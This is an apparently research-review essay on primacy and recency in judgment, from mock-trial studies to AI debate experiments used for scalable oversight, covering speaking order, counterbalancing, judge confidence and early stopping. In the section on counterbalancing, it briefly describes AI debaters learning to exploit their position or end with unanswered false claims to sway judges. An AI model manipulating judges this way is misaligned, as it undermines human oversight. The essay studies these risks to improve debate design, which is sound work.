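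In the journal version, *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) report that the shift was about as large in every order and did not mediate the effect of order on the judgments. They contrast this with consumer choices and risky decisions, where earlier researchers had found that it did. They suggest that coherence-based models of legal judgment may have to give recency more weight.

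An earlier calculation found that the full evidence makes Hans's guilt more than 99.9% probable. If that is right, ending with the exonerating evidence also made people less accurate. Even the highest average estimate, 64.1%, was far too low, and this order moved people further from the correct answer, so the final argument can mislead judges as well as protect them from an early mistake.

### Asking after each item or at the end

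Qiao and Lagnado directly compared the two ways of asking. They recruited 159 people online and gave them a nine-minute case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions a court later quashed. Each side had four items of evidence, which always came in the same order. Some people read the prosecution's evidence first, and others read the defence's first.

Participants in the step-by-step group gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after each of the eight items. Those in the end-of-sequence group did so after each set of four, so they made a judgment after hearing the first side as well as at the end. This makes the condition a less pure test of a single final judgment.

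The step-by-step group showed a clear recency effect. Participants who heard the prosecution last put the final probability of guilt at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.48 for those who heard the defence last, and their verdicts differed in the same direction. In the end-of-sequence group, order made no reliable difference to either measure.

The researchers recruited 95 people for a second study and analysed data from 93. Participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a set. Their final probabilities were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, a difference that could be due to chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from processing the latest evidence step by step, and that people who judge a whole set build a single explanation of it, so the order matters less.

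Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each new item or set of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if she were not. From these answers and each participant's previous probability of guilt, they calculated the new probability that Bayes' rule required.

In the step-by-step group, judgments did not differ reliably from the predictions of Bayes' rule at any single stage, even though this group showed an order effect. Both results are possible because the researchers based the predictions on each participant's own ratings of the evidence. If people in both orders had rated the same items equally and followed the rule exactly, they would have reached the same final judgment. The ratings probably depended on order, or else small departures from the rule added up over the stages. The second explanation has some support, because the judgments did differ from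 the predictions when all stages were taken together. Step ratings that agree with a judge's final answer therefore don't prove that order had no influence.

The judgments of whole sets departed from the predictions more clearly. In the second study, the last set moved people further than their own ratings predicted, whichever side came last. People who read the prosecution first should have ended at 0.70 but went down to 0.55 after reading the defence's set. People who read the prosecution last should have ended at 0.49 but went up to 0.61, although this gap fell just short of statistical significance.

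This makes the absence of an order effect less reassuring. If these participants had followed their own ratings, the side that came first would have gained about 20 points. They moved too far toward the last side, which roughly cancelled that advantage. Qiao and Lagnado also offer a more ordinary explanation, that people may find it hard to say how likely four items are all at once. In that case the predictions from their ratings are unreliable, and the apparent cancellation could come from poor answers.

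Engel and colleagues found recency even among people who gave no opinion until they had read everything, as the belief-adjustment model predicts for complex tasks. But Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect among people who judged only at the end, and they suggest that their case may not have been complex enough to overload people's memory.

Sample size may matter as well. The test result in their second study implies a margin of error of nearly 10 points around a gap of about 5, so a recency effect of 15 points would be at the edge of what their data allow. Engel and colleagues found an effect of about that size on the estimated probability of guilt when they compared the two extreme orders. The evidence is consistent with the idea that judging at the end of the sequence reduces recency, but it is too limited to show that doing so removes it.

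### Judgments halfway through

Giving running credences puts a judge into step-by-step mode, so Qiao and Lagnado's result suggests that the running credences Michael and colleagues collected could favour the last speaker. Wojciechowski and colleagues tested a milder version, with a single rating halfway, on 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. The participants read summaries of six real cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and rated guilt from 1 to 10. For three of the cases, they also rated guilt after reading only the first part.

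All four groups showed recency. Giving a rating halfway through pushed the final rating further toward the part that came last. People who rated the incriminating half before reading the exonerating half saw the defendant as more innocent than people who read both halves without rating the first. The researchers call this the Evaluation Bias.

The researchers found no reliable difference between the professionals and the others, but with groups of 18 to 40 people they could have missed a moderate one. Participants read the booklets at home, so nobody could check whether they had kept to the order. The researchers later reproduced both effects in a laboratory, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation.

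Other studies had different results. Engel and colleagues saw no effect when they asked participants halfway through to choose between guilty and not guilty, without giving a rating. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Yearsley and Pothos found that people who made more frequent judgments of guilt were less likely to abandon their initial belief. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which a tentative verdict affected student jurors' final verdicts.

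A question partway through can therefore leave the final judgment unchanged, keep it closer to the early evidence or push it further toward the late evidence. These studies differ in the question, the number of times people answered it and the kind of evidence, so they do not establish which of these differences matters. Anyone who collects running credences in a debate should at least compare the final verdicts with those of judges who were asked only at the end.

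### The older findings of primacy

Researchers have long found primacy outside the courtroom. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* recounts that people form a better impression of someone they hear described as "self-disciplined, logical, intelligent, gloomy, cynical, moody" than of someone described with the negative adjectives first. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw numbers one after another, guessed the average only at the end, and gave the earlier numbers more weight. The belief-adjustment model can account for both results because the tasks are simple and people in the number task answered only once.

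Some mock-trial researchers also found primacy. Engel and colleagues' review mentions a 1982 study in which jurors convicted more often when the strongest witness statements came first, and a 1985 study in which the defence did better if it made its opening statement early. An opening statement, unlike an item of evidence, gives jurors a way to interpret what follows. An early interpretation may influence jurors for longer than an early fact, particularly if later items are ambiguous. The opening turn in an AI debate usually contains both interpretation and facts.

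Whether people judge after each item or only at the end explains some of the conflict. Engel and colleagues cite Kerstholt and Jackson, who found recency whenever people judged after each item. When people judged only at the end, recency appeared only if they had also received background information. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a similar conflict in medicine, where one team found recency in family doctors' diagnoses. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham repeated the work with a different presentation and found no order effect. They thought one reason might be that the earlier team had asked for an initial judgment.

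But the response mode doesn't explain every result. In a 1969 experiment by Stone, mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case, and the side they read first had the advantage. The belief-adjustment model predicts the opposite for people who keep revising their judgments. The jurors also heard a final, forceful plea from the prosecution whichever side had come first, which makes the design hard to compare with the others.

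Order effects also differ between readers. Engel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kassin, Reddy and colleagues in which jurors watched an ambiguous piece of evidence, and one side explained it either before or after. People with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, were influenced more by an explanation given beforehand, while those with a low need were influenced more by one given afterwards. If this held for AI transcripts, a mathematician who enjoys working through an argument might be more open to an early framing than a casual reader, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

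Whether an order effect appears can also depend on what is measured. *Law and order effects* (2022) reports an experiment in which 407 law students read a murder case with the evidence in different orders. The researchers had predicted primacy, but they found recency. The students rated guilt as more likely when incriminating evidence came late, but conviction rates did not change.

Judges may also resist a first impression if warned about it. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a study in which such a warning somewhat reduced primacy. Carlson and Russo's jurors still distorted evidence after a similar warning, so a warning might make the opening count less in the verdict without making people rate each item impartially.

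### Why distortion doesn't guarantee a win for the first side

*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes a widespread tendency to explain primacy by confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. This explanation leaves out how strongly each new item would pull the judge if the bias did not distort it.

The earlier example can include both forces. A judge at 0.5 reads an item of +0.4 and rises to 0.7. Because the judge now favours the claim, they treat an opposing item of −0.4 as −0.3, and their belief falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.49. In the reverse order, the judge falls to 0.3, discounts the favourable item to +0.3 and rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The judge discounts the second item by a quarter in both orders, but the side that argued last still ends slightly ahead.

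The first side gains only if the judge sees the second item as weaker than about 0.29. At that value, the overshoot and the distortion cancel, so the judge reaches the Bayesian answer of 0.5 despite the distorted readings. Correcting only the distortion would then make the verdict worse.

Strong late evidence can also reverse the leaning, as it did when the two sides alternated in the likelihood-ratio example. If the coherence shift is measured after the verdict, the ratings will then agree with the last speaker, even though the judge leaned the other way for most of the case. This fits Engel and colleagues' data, where people moved their ratings toward their verdicts and their verdicts followed the evidence that came last.

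Engel and colleagues also describe how coherence could itself produce recency. Judges may pay most attention to the evidence they have just read, so that evidence has the most influence on which story they settle on, and they then adjust their ratings of the earlier evidence to fit that story.

How firmly people hold on to a favourite also matters. In *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, Canic and Pachur (2014) simulated people who compare options one after another and tend to stick with their current favourite. A sizeable primacy effect appeared only when the sequence was relatively short or the tendency to stick was rather strong. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy to grow with length, so the two models differ on long series. The simulated people were choosing between options, not weighing evidence for and against one claim, so the result doesn't settle what happens in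 a long debate. It does show that a bias toward the current favourite is not enough by itself to give the opening speaker a large advantage.

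## Choosing who speaks first in an AI debate

In most of the mock trials that found an order effect in complex cases, the side that came last had the advantage. But when Liu and colleagues at Brown University had people judge AI debates, the judges more often chose the side that spoke first. The difference is large, but the design of the experiment makes it hard to tell how much of it comes from speaking order.

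### Six turns about a detective story

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In turns 1 and 2, each side retold the story to a judge who had not read it, choosing facts that favoured its own case but accusing nobody. The sides made their accusations in turns 3 and 4. In turns 5 and 6 they rebutted each other without adding new evidence.

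For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical trick (anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or padding), for 68 debates in all. They kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one of six AI models toward the side using the trick and moved none away.

Each of the 369 people in the analysis judged one debate. They opened the turns in sequence, and had to wait for a countdown and mark each turn as read before they could open the next. The countdown ran at 600 words a minute, much faster than most people read, so the countdowns for the longest debate totaled only 83 seconds. Earlier turns stayed open, so forgetting is an unlikely cause of any order effect. The judges gave a single verdict after the last turn and earned an extra 50 cents if they chose the side accusing the real culprit.

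In the anchoring trick, a debater took a fact or interpretation from its own opening and kept returning to it as the standard for weighing everything else. The researchers gave the trick to the first speaker in half of the anchoring debates and to the second speaker in the other half, so it tests whether a debater gains by returning to its own opening rather than the effect of speaking order. The trick moved verdicts toward the side using it by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but only 74 judges saw an anchoring debate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to +20.4, so the true effect could be zero. Taken together, the four tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

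### How often judges chose the first speaker

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Judges who were wrong in the second case had chosen the first speaker, so the first speaker won 63% of the verdicts when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, a difference of only about 4 points. Overall, 224 of the 369 judges (61%) chose the first speaker. Judges were right 51% of the time across both arrangements, about what guessing would give.

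Judges favored the first speaker more strongly in the plain debates, where it won 75% of verdicts when it was right and 68% when it was wrong. However, only 72 people judged these debates.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges sided with the debater using a trick 67% of the time when that debater spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference follows from the first-speaker advantage, so it is not separate evidence that tricks work better from the first position. In the manipulated debates, the first speaker won an average of 58.3% of the verdicts across the two arrangements, and the second speaker won 41.7%. Including the 8.6 points that a trick added gives 66.9% for a first speaker with a trick and 50.3% for a second speaker with one. The 16.6-point gap between these figures is the same as the gap between 58.3% and 41.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the first-speaker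 advantage largely drives this result.

### Speaking order or the stories themselves

In Liu and colleagues' debates, side A always spoke first. It accused the culprit in two of the stories and the innocent suspect in the other two, and it accused the same suspect every time a story was debated. When the researchers compare debates in which the culprit's accuser spoke first with debates in which it spoke second, they are therefore also comparing one pair of stories with the other. If the culprit was easier to spot in the first pair, judges would have done better there even if order had no effect.

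In an appendix, Liu and colleagues claim that they can estimate the effect of position "without confounding" because they balanced speaking order against which side was right. However, they balanced it across only four stories. This stops a general preference for the truth from looking like a preference for the first speaker, as long as the truth is about equally easy to see in all four. It cannot separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. Adding the story to the statistical model would not help either, because the same side always spoke first in a given story.

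The reported p-value of less than 0.001 treats the 369 judges as independent tests of speaking order. The evidence is much weaker if we treat the four stories as the tests. The culprit's accuser opened in the two stories with the highest accuracy. If order had no effect and the researchers had chosen at random which two stories the accuser opened, this would happen one time in six.

Other figures in the study help show which explanation is more likely. The table shows how often three groups favoured the suspect accused by the first speaker. The website readers read the original stories as puzzles. Their column counts only the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate, and gives the share that went to the suspect the first speaker accused. The judges' column covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers coded. The AI models read the plain debates.

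| Story | Suspect accused by the first speaker | Website readers | Judges | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Culprit | 84% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | Culprit | 53% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Innocent | 42% | 71% | 3 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Innocent | 14% | 49% | 1 of 6 |

The researchers gave both debaters the strongest plausible case they could find, which would tend to make one-sided stories more evenly matched. That could explain why the judges were closer to an even split than the website readers in the first and last rows, but it does not explain the two middle rows, the necklace and the briefcase. Website readers were fairly evenly divided on both stories, while about two thirds or more of the judges chose the first speaker in each. The AI models did not favour the first speaker in this way, so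 the text of the debates probably did not strongly favour that side, although models can have order effects of their own.

These comparisons make a first-speaker advantage more plausible, but the main support comes from two stories, and a single clue can decide the verdicts in a story. In The Diamond Necklace, the culprit wore pointed heels that left dents in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence such as these dents, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second, only three judges relied mainly on physical evidence. Those debates may have given judges less useful evidence.

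The format may also have favoured the first speaker in ways that other formats would not. The judge learned what had happened from the first speaker, so part of the second speaker's opening was already familiar. The ban on new evidence in the rebuttals weakened the last turn. The belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect for a short, complex transcript like this one, so a confirmed first-speaker advantage would count against the model or show that the format matters a great deal.

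Liu and colleagues could easily have separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story. They wrote each rebuttal to answer a fixed summary of the opponent's claim, so no turn depended on the other side's exact words. They could have swapped the two speakers in each pair of turns, still had a readable debate, and shown each version to half of the judges.

### When the second speaker does better

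*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for the second speaker, but the judge was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four other models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, that had no correct answer. Each side spoke three times, and the second debater saw what the first had just written before replying. Each pair of models held 290 debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would usually win between about 128 and 162. The second debater won significantly more than half in every pairing except one.

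Speaking order may not explain all of the second debater's advantage. The first debater chose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the debater's own view. Debaters often gave up their view to suit this imaginary judge, so their opponents had to defend the abandoned view. The real judge was not told to play this character. On average, about 86% of its verdicts on a question went to the same position, regardless of who argued for it. If the judge tended to share the debaters' original views, the second debater would have won many debates because it was defending a position the judge already favored.

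Another experiment with AI models found an advantage for the first speaker. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weaker ones discussed a question in turn and settled it by majority. The strong model's influence on the answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. But these models could change their answers during the discussion, unlike debaters with assigned sides. The result shows that an early speaker can sway later speakers, but it does not show whether speaking first sways a judge.

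The size and direction of the order effect probably depend on who judges and on what the last speaker is allowed to do, so this evidence doesn't give a designer good reason to assume that one speaking position always wins. A designer can instead change the format so that order matters less, or vary the order so that neither side benefits overall.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the two usual formats. In a *sequential* debate, the second debater sees the first debater's argument from the current round before writing its own. In a *simultaneous* debate, both write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. Even in a simultaneous debate, the judge reads one argument before the other, and in the paper's transcripts the debater called Alice always appears above the one called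 Bob.

Speaking order affects how many arguments each side can answer. In a three-round sequential debate, the second debater can reply to all three of its opponent's arguments, while the first can reply to only two. The second debater can also save a new claim for the final turn, when the first debater can't challenge it. In a simultaneous debate, each side can reply to two arguments, and both final turns go unanswered.

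The freezer debate happens to work in either format because no turn depends on the other turn in its round. Turn 5, about the battery's missed service, answers turn 4 from the previous round, and turn 6, about the gaps in the temperature log, answers turn 3. A judge could read turn 6 before turn 5 without confusion. But if the door debater had used turn 6 to say that the missed service did not involve the battery, a judge who read turn 6 first would have seen the answer before the claim.

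Simultaneous turns remove the second debater's extra reply and make it possible to swap the speakers, but they slow the exchange. In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, Bob has to see Alice's two figures before he can say which one is wrong. With simultaneous turns, he has to wait until the next round, so the same argument needs more rounds and the judge has more to read. A debate that ends too soon leaves false claims unrefuted. Two unanswered final turns are fairer than one, but they can also leave the judge with twice as many unchecked claims.

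Carro and colleagues found a second-speaker advantage in their earlier experiment, so they used simultaneous turns with swapped arguments when they moved to human judges. This precaution makes sense in any debate where one side would otherwise see more than the other.

### Swapping the transcript or splitting the judges

Once the turns are simultaneous, a designer can show the same debate in both orders. A language model can read each version without remembering the other. A person who has just judged the freezer debate already knows about the backup battery when reading the swapped version and may repeat the first verdict, so it is better to show the two versions to different people.

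*Counterbalancing* means showing each order to an equal share of the judges. Suppose two sides have equally good cases and the first speaker wins 61% of the verdicts, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If the power-cut debater always opens, it wins 61% of the time even though its case is no better. If each side opens for half the judges, both win 50%. Counterbalancing can also mean giving each debate to one judge and letting each side open in half the debates. This needs no extra reading and stops order from favouring one side overall.

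Order can distort a study's results if it isn't counterbalanced. According to Kenton and colleagues, an earlier debate study by Khan and colleagues always listed the correct answer first when it used only one order. Judges who prefer whatever comes first would then look more accurate than they are. If Liu and colleagues had always had the culprit's accuser speak first, and if order explains their result, they would have reported an accuracy of about 63% instead of 51%.

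Khan and colleagues recommended judging every question twice, with the order reversed the second time. Kenton and colleagues tried this with AI judges and found that it required twice as much judging, made no significant difference to average accuracy and slightly reduced the variance. The similar average accuracy does not show that order was harmless, because they had already chosen at random whether the correct answer came first, so any advantage from position would have averaged out in the single-order debates too. They also generated a new debate for the reversed order instead of swapping the old one, so differences between the two verdicts could come from the new text as well as the new order.

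Counterbalancing corrects the average for order, but each verdict still depends on order as much as before. In the example of two equal sides, the power-cut debater wins 61% of verdicts when it opens and 39% when it goes second. So at least 22 of every 100 judges would have given a different verdict if they had read the other order. Counterbalancing spreads the judges' errors evenly between the sides, but no one can tell which verdicts are wrong.

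AI judges show the same problem on a simpler task. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models that compare pairs of responses and found that they favoured the first response only modestly on average. But when the researchers swapped the two responses, the models kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. Switches toward the first response in some cases can cancel out switches toward the second in others, so a small average preference for one position is not a good reason to trust a single verdict.

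How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. In training, a developer collects thousands of verdicts, so noise that favours neither side mostly averages out, though it slows learning. But even with counterbalancing, a debater can learn to exploit its position, for example by opening strongly when it speaks first and holding back its best claim when it speaks last. Random order removes the advantage of being assigned one answer, but both debaters still benefit from manipulating the judge.

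Counterbalancing also can't restore accuracy if speaking order helps false arguments more than true ones. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time if order had no effect. Speaking last adds 5 points to an honest debater's chances and 15 to those of a dishonest one, who can end with a false claim that nobody answers. The judges are right 75% of the time when the honest side speaks last and 55% when it speaks first. A balanced design averages these to 65%, which is 5 points lower than if order had no effect.

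When a particular verdict matters, such as whether to act on an AI system's advice, a designer needs several judges for each speaking order of the same debate. If the two groups agree, order is unlikely to have decided the result. If they disagree, the designer can add judges or ask for another round of debate on the disputed point. This requires extra reading, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions that justify the effort.

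### Giving the first speaker a closing reply

A designer who wants to keep sequential turns can let the first speaker answer the last turn, as American prosecutors can. In the freezer debate, the power-cut debater would get turn 7 and could try to explain the gaps in the temperature log. The second debater could then no longer end with an unchallenged claim.

A closing reply would give the first speaker both the opening and the last word. If judges favour whoever speaks first, this adds to the first speaker's advantage, and if they favour whoever speaks last, it moves that advantage from the second speaker to the first. The second speaker's final turn would no longer go unanswered, but the closing reply would, and it could also contain a false claim. The judge would have more to read as well.

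The content of the reply also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, for AI judges, extra text from one side in later turns can either inform the judge or provide misleading support for a bad answer. It attributes the benefit of debate to the opponent's competing way of checking the answer, which more arguments for the original answer do not provide. A closing reply that only repeats the first speaker's case would not provide it either.

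A safer reply would be short and would only answer points from the previous turn, with no new evidence. Liu and colleagues placed a similar limit on their rebuttals, but their debaters worked from a fixed pool of facts, which makes new evidence easy to spot. In an open-ended debate, someone has to decide whether a claim is new, and the judge may have already read it by then. The designer would still need to let each side open in half of the debates, because the reply does not make the two positions equal.

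## When judges change their minds and when they stop too early

A judge who favours one answer early may misread the rest of the debate or, if the rules allow it, stop reading, even when the designer has dealt with speaking order. Researchers have measured how often people change their initial opinion after reading an AI debate. Evidence about stopping early comes mainly from an older experiment with human debaters.

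### Opinions formed before the debate

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two claims on a narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For supersonic aircraft, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Someone who doubts that a reliable supersonic aircraft exists will tend to choose the second claim.

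Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, then each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant read one debate and chose again.

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but their headline result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from a single experiment with 92 people. In two others, participants followed the same procedure and then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. Their answers before that discussion provide two more tests of the debate itself. The numbers of people who switched, shown in the table, are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

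| Experiment | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across the three debate experiments combined, accuracy rises from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16, because the first group happened to start with more wrong answers to correct.

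About a quarter of the judges in the three debate experiments changed their answer. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched, compared with 16% of those who began with the right one. In the consultancy experiment more judges switched, but they did so at about the same rate whether they began wrong (41%) or right (44%). So people were quite willing to abandon a first opinion after hearing a single adviser, and the presence of an opponent made them more selective about when to switch.

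Judges' first opinions still strongly influenced their final answers. After the debates, 84% of the judges who started with the right answer were right, compared with 35% of those who started with the wrong one. Of the 134 judges who ended up wrong, 109 had been wrong from the start. Judges were not especially confident in their first opinions, with an average confidence of 58 in the 92-person experiment.

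Distortion may not explain all of this gap. People who begin with the right answer may know more about science and so follow the debate better. Stating an answer beforehand may also make people reluctant to change it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that reads the same debates without giving an opinion first.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's answers to related questions. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The difference could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the debate had changed the underlying belief.

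The researchers swapped the order of the arguments but gave results by order only for their AI judges. The human results therefore neither support nor contradict the first-speaker advantage that Liu and colleagues reported. Some of the AI judges were extremely sensitive to order. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model, showed no reliable effect.

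### Judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

The general beliefs in Carro and colleagues' study were mostly guesses about unfamiliar subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. Over three rounds, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, and the judge could question either of them.

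The 68 judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges and condition | Right before | Right after | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 24.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 38.3% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 28.2% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 34.8% |

Debate added about 7 points in both groups of judges studied by Rahman and colleagues. They describe it as most beneficial for mainstream judges, with an advantage of 15.2 points, but that figure is the final gap between debate and consultancy. It is large mainly because the single adviser in consultancy misled mainstream judges.

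The experiment is a weaker test of strong prior beliefs than it first appears. Sceptical judges began with almost the same accuracy as mainstream judges, so their general scepticism had barely affected their answers to these specific claims. In Carro and colleagues' 92-person experiment, 62% of those with a true general belief began with the right specific answer, compared with 20% of those with a false one. The 68 judges also each contributed many sessions, so the results are less certain than 896 independent judgments would be.

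In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often overturned the judge's first opinion. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, and the judge kept the right answer in only 49% of them. In another 83, the judge began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and the judge switched in 75%. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with the opposing adviser about 60% of the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often provoked resistance, but giving in seems to have been more common.

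In the debates, judges who began with the wrong answer were less likely to correct it the more confident they were. Of those with confidence below 40 out of 100, 61.5% switched to the right answer, compared with 50.0% of those between 40 and 70 and 33.3% of those above 70.

This pattern could appear even if confident judges read the debate fairly. Suppose one judge gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%. The first should change sides once the evidence favours the other answer by more than 1.5 to 1, but the second needs evidence of more than 9 to 1. If the evidence falls between those thresholds, only the first judge would switch, even if both weighed every argument correctly. Neither team collected ratings of individual arguments, which would show whether judges distorted the evidence.

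### Growing more confident without becoming more accurate

Reading more usually makes people more confident, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In the 92-person debate experiment, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, although accuracy improved. People who then discussed the question with one another gained another 5 points of confidence, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

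Recchia and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Confirmation Bias*, a study of people checking an AI system's answers. Participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. They could look for evidence wherever they liked, so a lack of information probably isn't the whole explanation.

Debate appears to limit the problem. Rahman and colleagues compared judges' confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50%. The judges of debates were still overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

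Carro and colleagues found that judges with a confidence of at least 85 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. But a quarter of these confident judges were still wrong. If judges are allowed to stop reading when they feel sure, many of these errors will occur before the other side has had a chance to correct them.

### Letting the judge end the debate

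In 2023, Michael and colleagues let judges choose when to end a debate. AI models argued poorly at the time, so the main experiment used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters could quote short passages from the science fiction stories at issue, which the judges had not read. Judges were right in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of consultancies with a human adviser.

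The judge gave a credence before the first round and after every round, and the debaters could see it. The judge could also write questions or comments, and then either asked for another round or ended the debate. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

The opening statements were simultaneous, so a judge who stopped after the first round had read two unchallenged speeches. Michael and colleagues examined every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the judge had stopped after one round in 25% of them. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could answer the reasoning behind the change. The researchers attribute both groups, 33% of the mistakes, to stopping too early.

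The evidence linking early stopping to wrong verdicts is weaker than it looks. The figures in the error analysis fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so the 33% that came after a single round is only eight debates. The researchers also don't report how many correct verdicts came after a single round. If that share was a quarter, early stopping would not explain the errors. Many wrong verdicts also had other causes, and the researchers could assign several causes to one debate. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, for example, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater.

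Michael and colleagues mostly report averages for judges' running credences. Judges in the human debates gained 0.09 bits of information per round, where one bit is the difference between giving the right answer 50% and giving it 100%. In the consultancies with human advisers, they gained only 0.01. At any point in a human debate, judges who gave a credence below 90% tended to be right more often than it implied, and those who gave one above 90% tended to be right less often than it implied. These averages don't show how many judges swung back and forth, or how many stayed with the side they first preferred. Michael and colleagues released a dataset of their debates, and if it includes the credence from each round, other researchers could count these cases.

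The paper includes a few full transcripts, which the researchers chose because they were interesting. One debate was about why a Russian agent in a spy story had sold weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan. The judge gave that answer a credence of 50% before the debate, then 30%, 60% and 99% after successive rounds. It fell to 30% because the judge misread the honest debater's evidence and complained that it did not mention weapons. The debater pointed out that it did, and the judge apologised in the next round. If the judge had stopped after the first round, this would have been another wrong verdict.

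The debater could make the correction because the judge's comment showed what the judge had missed. This supports collecting running credences along with reasons, although the mock-trial evidence suggests that asking for repeated judgments may favour whoever speaks last.

### What another round is worth

Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score, ranked the judges on a leaderboard, and asked them to make their average as high as possible. The score for one debate was:

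S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is 0 for a credence of 100%, −1 for 50%, and −2 for 25%. Each extra round subtracts 0.05, because the researchers wanted to know what judges could achieve with limited time.

The first term rewards honesty. Suppose a judge believes that an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.72. Reporting 99% lowers the expected score to −1.34, because the 20% chance of a heavy loss outweighs the small gain when the answer is right.

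The same calculation gives the most a judge can gain by reading on. The best possible score before the deduction for rounds is 0, so a judge who expects a score of −0.72 can gain at most 0.72, and only if further reading removes all doubt.

| Credence in the favoured answer | Expected score if the judge stops | Score if the favoured answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.72 | −2.32 |
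| 90% | −0.47 | −3.32 |
| 99% | −0.08 | −6.64 |
| 99.5% | −0.045 | −7.64 |

The table leaves out the 0.05-bit penalty for another round. At 99.5% confidence, even a round that settled the question completely would gain the judge only 0.045 bits, so the judge should stop. The break-even point is about 99.4%.

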